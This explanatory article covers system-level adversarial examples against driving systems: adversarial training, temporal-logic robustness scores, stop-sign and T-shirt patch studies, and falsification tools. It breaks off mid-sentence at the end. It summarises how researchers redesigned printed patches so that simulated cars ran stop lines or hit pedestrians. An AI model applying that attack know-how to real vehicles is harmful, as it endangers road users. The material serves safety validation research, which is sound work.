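# Adversarial examples that cause system-level failure, and their use in adversarial training

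## What is a system-level adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that differs only slightly from an ordinary input but makes the model give a wrong output. For example, changing a few pixels in a photograph of a stop sign can make a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories) label it a yield sign, even though a person still sees a stop sign. Researchers have studied such inputs to neural networks since 2013, mostly by testing a model on its own, one image at a time.

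A system-level adversarial example is an altered input, or a change to the surroundings, that makes a whole running system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot, violate its safety or functional requirement. This is a stricter test than causing an error in the model, which is only one part of the system, because a model can err without consequence. If a detector misses a distant stop sign in one video frame and finds it in the next, the car still stops. The missed detection is a component-level error, meaning a wrong output from one part of the system, whereas driving through the junction without stopping would be a system-level failure.

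### The usual definition and ordinary adversarial training

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, state the usual problem as an optimisation. Given an input x and a classifier f, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that moves the label into a set T of labels the attacker wants:

minimise μ(δ) subject to f(x + δ) ∈ T

Here μ measures the size of the change, for example as the Euclidean length of δ. If T contains every label except the one the model gave to x, any change of label counts as a success. If T contains only "yield sign", the attack is targeted.

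Many attacks turn the problem round. They fix how large the change may be and look for the change within that limit that most increases the model's loss, the number that training reduces and that is high when the model's output is far from the correct label. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel and then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

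δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This is a white-box attack, which requires access to the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and can either query the model many times or train a substitute model on those outputs and attack the substitute.

Adversarial training puts the attack to use by training the model on inputs that currently defeat it. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the standard form in 2017, which Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, restate. With w for the model's weights, y for the correct label and Δ for the set of permitted changes, the aim is to find

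min over w of the average over (x, y) of ( max over δ in Δ of L(w, x + δ, y) )

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each training example that most increases the loss. Training is the outer minimisation, which chooses weights that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice the two steps alternate. A simple version alters each image with the fast gradient sign method, adds the loss on the altered image to the loss on the original, and takes an ordinary training step on the sum, treating the alteration as fixed for that step.

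Neither formula accounts for anything beyond the model's output, such as the car's speed, its distance to the junction or how the brakes respond.

### The loop around the model

A model in a vehicle or robot is part of a loop with four stages. In the sensing stage, sensors and the models that interpret their data estimate what is nearby. A planner then chooses a course of action, such as slowing down for an obstacle, and a controller turns the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. Finally, the machine moves in a way that depends on its mass, speed and tyres, which changes the next camera image. The loop usually repeats many times a second. Some systems merge stages, and in an end-to-end design one neural network maps camera images directly to steering and braking. A system's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does.

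Dreossi and colleagues use an automatic emergency braking system as their running example. A camera and a neural network detect obstacles ahead of the ego vehicle (the vehicle that the system under test controls). A controller uses the vehicle's speed and its distance to the obstacle to regulate acceleration and braking. A wrong classification affects the vehicle's motion only through this controller.

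A system operates in a closed loop when its actions change what it senses next. In an open-loop test, the tester feeds in recorded images and scores the outputs, so a wrong output has no effect on the next image. Simulation with log replay falls between the two, because the ego vehicle moves freely but the other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what it does. Closing the loop can make an error matter less or more. One missed frame may have no lasting effect because the next frame corrects it, but a longer run of missed frames brings the car closer to the obstacle at full speed, so a correct detection may come too late.

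### System, environment, specification

The system-level definition borrows its notation from formal verification, which checks designs against precisely stated requirements. S is the system, including any neural network inside it. E is the environment it operates in, such as the road, the weather and other drivers. Φ is the specification, a precise statement of what the whole system must do. S‖E is the system and environment running together, and the question is whether S‖E satisfies Φ.

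A counterexample is a concrete input or environment in which the system violates its specification, and falsification is the automated search for one, usually by running simulations. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the same scheme for aircraft, cars and robots: the specification defines the desired behaviour, a failure is any violation of it, and falsification searches for disturbances in the environment that cause a failure. A later textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, teaches this approach.

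For a single network C inside the system, the later journal version of *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, by Seshia, Jha and Dreossi, describes a search for a modification δ, from a set of permitted modifications, such that C misclassifies x + δ and the misclassification causes S‖E to violate Φ. A modification that causes only the misclassification is an adversarial example in the usual sense. The wider definition, which searches over environments, also includes cases where no component errs. For example, another driver may cut in so sharply that the planner chooses badly even though the camera network has labelled everything correctly.

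The 2019 formalization describes any attack by three constraints: the altered input must be admissible, it must lie within some distance of the original, and it must produce the behaviour the attacker wants. The third constraint concerns the label for an ordinary adversarial example, whereas for a system-level one it requires the closed loop to violate Φ. The first two constraints usually change as well, because the search takes place in a description of the scene (positions, colours, brightness) that a renderer turns into an image. Changes to these quantities are called semantic perturbations. For example, moving a parked car half a metre to the left may alter thousands of pixels by large amounts, yet it is a small and ordinary change to the street.

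Starting from the whole system also avoids the need to define formally what the network should recognise. Nobody can write down a formula for which arrays of pixels show a car. In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) therefore advises engineers to specify the end-to-end behaviour first, since "keep a minimum distance" is easy to state and doesn't mention the network's inputs or outputs. However, the search for failures is harder at the system level. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different values, a number with more than four million digits, and the search must also cover the vehicle's motion.

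### Scoring a run against a formula

Engineers often write Φ in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how measured quantities change over time, which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. For the braking system, let d(t) be the distance in metres between the ego vehicle and the obstacle at time t. The requirement "always, distance at least 2 m" for a run of length T becomes

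Φ = G ( d(t) ≥ 2 ), for 0 ≤ t ≤ T

where G, for "globally", means "at every moment". Read as a yes-or-no statement, the formula is true of a run if the distance never drops below 2 m.

The same formula also yields a number, and that number guides most searches. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, treat this quantitative reading. The rules are short. A condition of the form "v is at least c" scores v − c. "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger, while "not" reverses the sign. "Always" works like a long chain of "and", so it takes the smallest score over time. Applied to the braking formula, they give

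ρ = (smallest distance during the run) − 2

The result, called the robustness value, is positive when the run satisfies the specification and negative when it violates it, and its size shows by how much. Zero marks the boundary. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on software that computes these values, gives the example of a controller whose output must stay at or below 1.1. A run that peaks just under the limit scores +0.048, and one that overshoots scores −0.198. A yes-or-no verdict would show that the first run passed, but not how narrowly. The margin matters a lot for a search, because a run that barely passed is a good place to look for one that fails.

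In machine learning, "robustness" normally means a model's resistance to altered inputs, but the robustness value describes one run of one system. To avoid confusion, *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) calls it the "STL satisfaction value".

The meaning of the score also depends on the formula. Yamaguchi and colleagues consider the rule "whenever a request arrives, a response must follow within 5 time units". In one of their runs, no request arrives, but the run scores +1 because the request signal stays 1 unit below the level that triggers the rule. The score then measures the environment rather than how the system responds, much as a braking system would score high on an empty road because nothing requires it to brake.

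### A worked example

A car travels at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 6 m/s every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, 13.4² / (2 × 6), or about 15 m. This assumes that the brakes engage at full strength the moment the detector reports the obstacle.

Suppose the detector misses the obstacle until it is 25 m away. The car needs 15 m to stop, so its smallest distance to the obstacle is 10 m and the robustness value is 10 − 2 = +8. If the detector misses the obstacle until it is 12 m away, the car cannot stop in time and hits it at about 6 m/s (√(13.4² − 2 × 6 × 12)). The smallest distance is then zero and the robustness value is −2.

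| Detection at | Outcome | Smallest distance | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | stops in time | 10 m | +8 |
| 16 m | stops, but too close | 1 m | −1 |
| 12 m | hits at about 6 m/s | 0 m | −2 |
| 5 m | hits at about 11 m/s | 0 m | −2 |

In all four cases, the detector fails to report an obstacle in plain view. The first and third cases differ only by 13 m of road, or about one more second of missed detection. The boundary between meeting and violating the specification is 17 m, the stopping distance plus the required margin. An attack that hides the obstacle at 60 m but stops working by 30 m does not violate the specification, however many frames it affects. The system-critical range is the set of distances at which a detection error can still change whether the vehicle stops in time.

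The second row is a failure without a collision, because the specification requires a gap of 2 m and the car leaves 1 m. Distance cannot fall below zero, so this formula gives every collision a score of −2, and a search guided by the score will not favor the impact at 11 m/s over the one at 6 m/s in the last two rows. Accounting for severity requires adding impact speed to the specification. The calculation also neglects the delay before the brakes act. A half-second delay would use up 6.7 m and reduce the first row's score from +8 to about +1.3.

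### Training against the worst environment

Adversarial training carries over to whole systems with the same two-level structure. The weights of a classifier give way to the policy π, and the altered images give way to environments e drawn from a set F. In place of the loss on one label stands the return U(π, e), the total reward that the policy collects over a run. (A designer may use the robustness value of the run as the reward.) The aim is to find

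max over π of ( min over e in F of U(π, e) )

An adversary picks the environment in which the policy does worst, and training searches for the policy with the best worst-case result. Each evaluation requires a full simulated run, whereas ordinary adversarial training needs only a pass through a network.

The set F needs limits. In the braking example, suppose the adversary can place an obstacle 5 m in front of a car already travelling at 13.4 m/s. If the car can only brake, every policy scores −2, so maximising the worst-case score does not favour a careful policy over a reckless one. If the policy also controls the car's speed beforehand, the result is worse, because the formula rewards a car that hardly moves.

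*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the effect in a small grid world. An agent on a platform surrounded by lava must find a goal it cannot see. It loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps, and 15 points if it steps into the lava. An adversary that may hide the goal anywhere learns to put it in the lava, where no agent can succeed. The agent then learns to jump into the lava at once, because losing 15 points is better than losing 20 in a fruitless search. This behaviour is useless for every goal the agent could have reached. Training on randomly placed goals produced the same result, because most random positions were in the lava.

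Their remedy is to count an environment as feasible only if some policy can obtain a return of at least λ in it. The designer chooses λ, and the adversary receives a large penalty for choosing an infeasible environment. This restored sensible behaviour in the lava world. The driving equivalent is a solvable scenario, a hazardous situation in which the tested system could have avoided the failure with some feasible action. If the return is the robustness value and λ = 0, the car in the worked example can solve any scenario in which the obstacle comes into view at 17 m or more. It could solve more scenarios if it could also swerve.

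This boundary is hard to draw in practice. If the set is too narrow, the policy is unprepared for conditions it will meet, and if the set is too wide, the policy becomes overcautious. Lanier and colleagues point out that the true feasible set is generally unknown. They estimate it by training a separate agent on each candidate environment, so a scenario counts as impossible whenever that agent fails to learn, even if a better agent would have succeeded. They tested the method only on the grid world and three simulated robots under random pushes, where they could compute the feasible set independently.

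### The four proposals of 2018

*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, by Dreossi and colleagues, makes the fullest early case for judging adversarial examples by their effect on the whole system, and it offers four proposals.

Their first proposal is to search over semantic perturbations, which are changes that could arise naturally where the system operates. They give these priority but accept that arbitrary pixel changes are still worth studying for security. Their second proposal is to use system-level specifications, because misclassifications differ in their consequences. In their example, a search that alternates between the whole system and the network found two vehicles that the network failed to recognise. One was too far away to be a hazard, while the other was close by and slightly on the wrong side of the road.

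Third, they propose training models on the system-level counterexamples that such a search finds, which they tried on a simulated braking system with mixed results. Fourth, they propose using the confidence score that a network usually gives with each label. The surrounding system could use this score when deciding what to do, and analysts could use it to look first at the network's high-confidence errors.

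The evidence for the fourth proposal is thin. The researchers trained a small network to recognise cows on a road, using a loss that does not penalise a wrong label if the network was only slightly more confident in it than in the right one. With the tolerance set at 0.1, accuracy on a set of counterexamples rose from 11% to 89%, while accuracy on the original test images fell from 69% to 50%. The same network with an ordinary loss had reached 95%. If "cow" and "not cow" images were equally common, guessing would also give about 50%, and the other error measure in the experiment stayed close to its value for guessing too. The network may therefore have improved on the counterexamples more by favouring one answer than by learning to avoid confident mistakes. The researchers called the result very preliminary.

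The journal version regroups the last two proposals into special loss functions, which now include confidence, and the addition of counterexamples to the training data. Seshia and colleagues also add an economic argument that protecting a network against pixel-level attacks is unnecessary where those attacks cause no system-level failure, and that developers, particularly of small embedded devices, could put that effort elsewhere. The amount of effort this would save depends on how many successful attacks on a model are harmless once the model is part of a moving vehicle.

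## Why do many successful attacks on a model leave the system unharmed?

A self-driving car brakes for a sign or obstacle once its tracking software has a record of it, not in response to a single camera frame. That record can form at any time before it is too late to brake, so an attack can defeat the detector in most frames without changing where the car stops. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured this for stop signs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*

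### Printed stop signs and a simulated car

The researchers tested evasion attacks, in which a pattern printed on a sign makes a detector fail to report the sign. They paired published attacks with four detectors: three versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors that process an image in one pass, and the slower Faster R-CNN. The original teams had not released their code, so the researchers rebuilt two attacks and, for a third, printed sign images that its creators had shared.

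Simulators poorly reproduce how a camera sees printed colours in daylight, so the researchers measured the detectors on a real road and simulated the stages after detection. They placed each printed sign at the roadside and filmed it with a phone at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, divided into nine bands. They then ran the detectors on the video and calculated each detection rate from at least 400 frames.

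In the simulator, a car drove towards a stop sign. The simulator supplied a correct detection for every frame, and the test software randomly deleted detections at the miss rate measured for that distance. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of the frames filmed in a distance band, the simulated car lost about 60% of its detections there. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo (an open-source driving system) and standard speed and steering controllers, running in a closed loop.

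The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed from varied starting positions. It never crossed the stop line with any of the five attack-detector pairs, even though their miss rates, averaged over the nine bands, ranged from 5.2% to 71.2% and four of the five were above 40%. Ten runs without a violation are still consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 26%. Pooling the three speeds for one attack lowers that limit to about 10%.

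The 71.2% miss rate also overstates the patch's effect. It is a simple average over the distance bands, and beyond 20 m this detector, YOLO v2, never found the ordinary sign either. The ordinary sign's miss rate, averaged the same way, is 66%. The patch reduced detection only in the last 10 m, where the detector found the ordinary sign in every frame but missed the patched one in 10% to 42% of frames. Between 10 and 20 m, it found the patched sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The patch had a larger effect on YOLO v5, the newest of the four detectors, raising the average miss rate from 26% to 41%.

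### How a tracker absorbs missed frames

A tracker links detections from successive frames into a track, a running record of one object and its position. It creates a track after H detections in a row and deletes it after R misses in a row. While the track exists, the planner treats the object as present, even in frames where the detector reports nothing. Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, Autoware.AI (another open-source driving system) uses 3 and 5, and one research tracker uses 4 and 40.

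Once the car is tracking the sign, an attack must therefore cause R misses in a row. If the detector misses the sign in each frame independently with probability p, the chance that it misses the sign in all R frames of a given stretch is p^R.

| Miss rate per frame | 6 misses in a row | 40 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.05 | about 1 in a billion |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.015 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.67 |

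An attack with a 60% miss rate, which looks successful in a paper about detectors, has only a 5% chance of deleting the track in any given six frames. The overall chance is higher because the approach to a sign contains many such stretches. At 20 frames a second, the chance of at least one run of six misses in one second is about 29% at a 60% miss rate and 97% at a 90% miss rate. With R = 40, deletion takes two full seconds without a detection, and a car at 35 mph covers 31 m in that time.

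Deleting the track isn't enough either, because the tracker creates a new one after H detections in a row. With H = 4 and a miss rate of 60%, any given four frames have a 2.6% chance of creating a new track. At a miss rate of 90%, the chance is 0.01%.

This arithmetic probably makes the car look safer than it is, because it assumes that frames are independent. Neighbouring frames show almost the same picture, so a detector that misses the sign in one is likely to miss it in the next, which makes long runs of misses more common. The simulation by Wang and colleagues has the same weakness, because the software deleted detections at random within each band. Replaying the sequences of hits and misses from the video might have produced some violations.

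### The distances at which a miss matters

The other reason for the lack of violations is the distance at which the misses occurred. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to stop, so an attack has to remove the track before the car is that close. One of the attacks on YOLO v3 had an average miss rate of 53.1%, but the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames when the car was 15 to 20 m away. At that rate, the chance of six misses in a row is less than one in a million.

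For a stop sign, the system-critical range runs from the distance where the detector starts to find an ordinary sign down to the braking distance. Farther out, the detector misses the sign even without an attack. When measured only within this range, the miss rate fell from 71.2% to 33.1% for the attack on YOLO v2 and from 41.0% to 26.6% for the attack on YOLO v5.

The results for YOLO v5 show the pattern band by band. The last column is for a patch that the researchers redesigned to account for the car's braking and tracking.

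| Distance to the sign | Ordinary sign missed | Original patch missed | Redesigned patch missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The original patch worked best at distances where the detector already had trouble finding the ordinary sign. Within 25 m it had little effect, so a car at 35 mph, which needs about 20 m to stop, still had time to detect the sign and brake. With the redesigned patch, the detector almost never found the sign until the same car was 20 m away, and the car crossed the line in all ten runs. At 25 mph, the car needs only about 10 m to stop, so it could still brake in time when the detector found the redesigned sign in 96% of frames between 10 and 15 m, and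 it stopped in every run.

### Designing the attack around the car

The redesign rests on two observations about how a car approaches a sign. Earlier attackers had optimised their patches for signs of many sizes in the image, drawn evenly from a chosen range. On a real approach the sizes are far from even. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with size s = fL/D, where f is the focal length of the camera. If the car travels at constant speed v and the camera takes η frames per second, the number of frames per unit of size is

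ηfL / (v s²)

A sign therefore appears small in most frames and large in only a few, so the researchers weighted each size s by 1/s². They also optimised the patch only for sizes that correspond to the system-critical range, so that it did not have to work at distances where fooling the model would not cause a system failure. In a separate test that supports this choice, a patch optimised for a narrow range of small sizes had an average miss rate of 70.5%, compared with 51.9% for one optimised for a much wider range.

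Wang and colleagues then tried each change alone in six combinations of attack and speed. The original attacks caused no violations in any of them. Weighting the sizes raised the average violation rate to 20%, confining the range raised it to 28%, and doing both raised it to about 70%. These averages come from only ten runs per combination, and the results were uneven. Weighting alone made no difference in four of the six combinations, and most of its effect came from YOLO v2 at 25 mph, where violations rose to 90%. The comparison leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph. The researchers say they included only cases where the ordinary sign caused no violations, but elsewhere they report none for the ordinary sign at those speeds.

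The car's settings also affect whether the original patches cause violations. With YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the researchers tested three trackers at two braking strengths. The original patch caused no violations with any tracker when the car braked at 6 m/s². At a gentler 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The average over all six combinations was 18%, compared with about 98% for the redesigned patch.

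Gentle braking lengthens the stopping distance to about 36 m, and at that distance YOLO v5 detects even an ordinary sign in only about a quarter of frames, so some of these violations might have happened without the patch. The researchers report no violation rate for the ordinary sign under these settings, so the patch's contribution is unknown.

An older attack on pedestrian detection, a printed T-shirt published in 2020 that hides its wearer from a detector, did much more damage. In the same kind of simulation, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and in 82% after the redesign. With the original shirt and YOLO v2, the car hit the pedestrian in 20% of runs at 25 mph and in every run at 30 and 35 mph. This detector missed the wearer in 86% of frames between 15 and 20 m, the distances at which the car had to decide whether to brake. The paper's conclusion that representative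 earlier attacks have no effect on the system therefore holds for its stop-sign attacks but not for evasion attacks in general.

All these attacks assume full access to the detector, and no one tested them by driving a real car toward the signs. The simulated car relied only on its camera. The researchers suggest checking camera detections of pedestrians against lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, which would make a system-level failure harder to cause.

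### Sign recognition in cars on sale

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested the same three attack methods on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The cars' software is closed, so the researchers optimised patches against two public detectors and tested whether they also worked on the cars. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs, including one that recognises both. This gave 30 combinations of patch, sign and car, each of which the researchers tested three times.

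The patch never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for patches transferred between academic detectors. Although the average was low, that one car was vulnerable to a patch from 2018, which succeeded in all three runs.

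The researchers counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. This tests the whole sign-recognition function, including any memory it has, but not the car's braking.

They also found that most of the cars keep a detected sign in memory much longer than a tracker does. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had stood. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only on passing that spot. A patch has to work throughout the approach to hide a sign from such a car, because one second of detection is enough for the car to store the sign.

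Memory cannot fully explain the failures, because all six patches also failed on the fourth car, which no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds. A simpler reason may be that a patch made for one detector often fails on another. The low test speed also gave the cars far more opportunities to detect the sign than they would have at 30 mph. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Covering 50 m takes about 22 seconds at that speed, compared with less than 4 at 30 mph.

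To estimate the effect of memory at normal speeds, Wang, Xie and colleagues divide the approach into m windows, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the attack succeeds in window i with probability fᵢ, then

hiding a real sign succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

showing a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five windows, it succeeds in hiding a sign 3% of the time and in showing a false one 97% of the time. Averaging over frames, as is usual, would give 50% for both.

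For the patch for YOLO v2, the formula gives a much lower figure than the average miss rate. The miss rates in the later paper match those of 2023 in every band. They average 71.2% over 45 m and 56.8% over 30 m, but their product, after allowing for memory, is 6.6%. For the strongest of the three hiding attacks, the figure fell less, from 87.1% to 45.1%. These are rough estimates because they treat the windows as independent and average over assumed windows of 0.05 to 1 second.

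The same memory that protects a car from missing a real stop sign could also make false signs more dangerous, because the car could hold on to a false one. For one method that can both hide and fake a stop sign, the formula gives a success rate of 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking with full access to the detector. On other detectors, the same patches had rates of 12.4% and 64.2%. The researchers calculated these rates from detector tests and did not show the cars any false signs.

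### Detection scores and safe driving

False objects also explain why a detector's accuracy is a poor guide to the car's safety. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) compared accuracy with safety in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*. They attacked two detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, which locate objects in three dimensions from a pair of cameras. They then passed the detections from 600 recorded street scenes to a planner, which had to find a path to a point 15 m ahead.

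They scored the detectors by average precision, which falls when a detector misses real objects or reports objects that aren't there. They scored the car by its safe driving rate, the share of scenes in which the planner found a path that led to no collision.

| Attack, with the car keeping its lane | Average precision | Safe driving rate |
|---|---|---|
| DSGN, none | 70.9% | 95.8% |
| DSGN, faint change to every pixel | 22.0% | 96.0% |
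| Stereo R-CNN, none | 56.5% | 95.3% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch at a random position | 53.2% | 80.1% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch in the region of the car's path | 47.8% | 54.7% |

A faint change to the whole image cut DSGN's precision by more than two-thirds but had no measurable effect on safe driving. A patch in a random place lowered Stereo R-CNN's precision by only about 3 points but its safe driving rate by 15 points. The precision figures are for the easiest class of objects in the dataset.

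Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to where the false objects appear. The changes to the whole image mostly produced false objects at the roadside, which lowered precision but didn't obstruct the car. The patch could put a false object in the car's way, where one affects the planner more than many beside the road. When the researchers placed the patch on the side the car was not heading for, safe driving hardly changed.

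Most of the lost safety came from the planner finding no path. With the patch in the region of the car's path, the planner found a path in 57.5% of scenes, down from 96.4%, while collisions among the planned paths rose only from 1.1% to 4.7%. A car that finds no path may brake or stop, which is often a milder failure than a crash. The planner also ran only once per scene, on a single pair of images. In a closed loop, the ghost obstacle might vanish in the next frame, allowing the planner to recover, or the obstacle might persist and cause the car to stop in traffic.

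### What researchers measure now

Attack papers have often left out the vehicle's behaviour. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) searched three databases for papers from 2017 to January 2024 and found 9,748 results. According to the version revised in 2025, filtering by journal or conference left 1,125 of these, reading titles left 83 and reading abstracts left 30. Following citations raised the number to 50, and reading those papers in full left 21.

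The search terms were broad, and most of the 9,748 results were removed because of their topic or where they were published, so 21 of 9,748 is not a success rate for attacks. In the last step, the researchers removed papers that tested an attack only on a dataset, papers that ran a vehicle but did not report what it did after the model's error, and papers about attacks on sensor hardware. Since they kept only papers that reported a system-level failure, the collection cannot show how often attacks fail to cause one.

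Of the 21 papers, 18 concern cars and three concern drones. Most of the experiments took place in simulators, and most gave the attacker full access to the model. Thirteen papers study attacks on the perception stage, and seven study attacks on end-to-end networks, which have no separate tracker between the camera and the steering.

Studies from 2026 more often score the vehicle's behaviour. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 stop-sign result as a main reason for testing on real hardware in a closed loop. *AD$^2$* (2026) runs three existing attacks on two end-to-end driving models in a closed-loop simulator and scores driving as the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also records how a run goes wrong,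 distinguishing a car that freezes from one that leaves the road.

Current end-to-end planners are still vulnerable to printed patches, at least in tests that score their plans against recorded drives. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests such planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from these recordings. On one representative drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent the car off the road or in the wrong direction. The most resilient planner lost 10.2% of its driving score to the patch, but it was still highly vulnerable to direct changes to its input pixels.

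These results come from a different kind of system than the one in the stop-sign experiment, so they neither confirm nor overturn that experiment's findings. The newest detector in that experiment dates from 2020, and a better one would presumably detect an ordinary sign from farther away, giving the car more frames in which to start a track. An end-to-end network has no explicit rule that keeps a sign in memory for R frames, so any persistence must be learned. It also controls the steering, where small errors can build up over successive frames.

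## How can a search find conditions under which the whole system fails?

In the braking example, one formula gave the stopping distance, so arithmetic was enough to find the failures. In a full driving system, the outcome depends on neural networks, control software and a physics simulator. Many simulators provide no gradients to guide the search, so an engineer can only choose the conditions, run the simulation and look at the result.

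Corso and colleagues divide the work on such black-box systems into three tasks. Let x be the conditions of a run, p(x) their probability in normal operation, and ρ(x) the robustness value of the run.

- Falsification looks for any x with ρ(x) < 0 and returns one counterexample.
- Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the x with the highest p(x) among those with ρ(x) < 0, so it returns a counterexample that could plausibly occur.
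- Failure-probability estimation returns a number, the probability that ρ(x) < 0 when x follows p.

One counterexample can be enough to expose a bug. Certifying a system usually calls for the probability, which takes many more runs to obtain.

### The search loop

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, describe a toolkit that runs falsification as a loop:

1. The engineer chooses semantic parameters, such as the positions of other cars, and a range for each.
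2. A sampler picks a value for every parameter.
3. The simulator runs the whole system under those conditions.
4. A monitor computes the robustness value from the recorded run.
5. The sampler uses the score to choose the next point, and the loop repeats until a run fails or the budget is gone.

In one of their examples, a simulated car must change lanes to get around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the lane change begins when that distance drops below 15 m. The specification requires the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot during the lane change. The search could vary the starting position and angle of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the lane-changing car's speed and reaction time.

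The search found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange. The ego vehicle then changed lanes too late and hit the broken-down car. The search could find this failure without anyone suspecting orange cars in advance, but only because colour was among the parameters it varied. The researchers call the guided search efficient, but for this example they report neither the number of runs nor a comparison with random sampling.

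VerifAI stores the counterexamples in a table with one column per parameter, which helps an engineer see what the failures have in common. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) applies VerifAI to a network that guides a taxiing aircraft.

### Describing the scenes

Choosing every parameter independently produces many useless scenes, such as cars that overlap or face sideways across a lane. *Scenic* (2018) introduced a programming language, also called Scenic, that lets an engineer describe a distribution over sensible scenes. Each run of a Scenic program samples one scene, with a specific position, orientation and colour for every object. A program of about 20 lines can generate any number of different scenes of bumper-to-bumper traffic.

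The language has phrases for geometric relations, so a program can place a car "on" a lane or a few metres behind another car. It also has "require" statements, which every sampled scene must satisfy. The later journal version, *Scenic* (2020), covers how cars and pedestrians behave over time as well as where they start.

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to recreate a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a car turning left hit a self-driving car going straight through a junction. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden each car from the other. Their Scenic program puts the two moving cars at random points along their lanes. It shifts a stationary, view-blocking car up to half a metre to either side and places a second one 5 to 8 m behind it. The researchers then ran many variations to find how early a warning from a "smart" junction would have to arrive for the self-driving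 car to brake in time.

The distributions in such a program are the engineer's assumptions. A 3% crash rate in sampled scenes implies a 3% crash rate on real journeys through the junction only if the program matches real traffic.

### Choosing the next point

Random sampling ignores earlier scores. If a fraction p of conditions causes a failure, it needs 1/p runs on average to find one. This is sometimes good enough. In 1,000 runs of a learned controller that balances a pole on a cart, VerifAI found 38 failures, or about one in every 26 runs. (The researchers describe these samples once as random and once as guided by a reward function, so 3.8% may not be the controller's natural failure rate.)

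Random points also form clumps and leave gaps. A Halton sequence spreads its points evenly. To get the i-th value, write i in base 2, reverse the digits and put them after the binary point. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100 in base 2, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. For a second parameter, base 3 gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9. The first 15 values in base 2 divide the range into 16 equal gaps, whereas 15 random values have a 38% chance of leaving any given sixteenth of the range empty. Covering the space evenly becomes impractical as parameters are added, because trying every combination of just two values for each of 20 parameters takes about a million runs.

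Bayesian optimisation uses the earlier scores. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness value at untried points and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. One common rule picks the point with the lowest value of

predicted robustness − κ × uncertainty

where κ sets how strongly the search favours unexplored conditions. Suppose the model predicts 3 ± 1 at one point and 5 ± 4 at another. With κ = 2, these score 1 and −3, so the search tries the second point, where a failure is more credible despite the better prediction. The extra calculation is worthwhile when each simulation is slow. Gaussian processes cope poorly with many parameters or many samples, however, as Corso and colleagues note. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) uses a different kind of substitute, a synthesised program that stands in for the neural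 controller.

The cross-entropy method learns where to sample. It draws a batch of points from a distribution q with settings θ, keeps the points with the lowest robustness values, and moves the distribution towards them. The new settings are the θ that maximises

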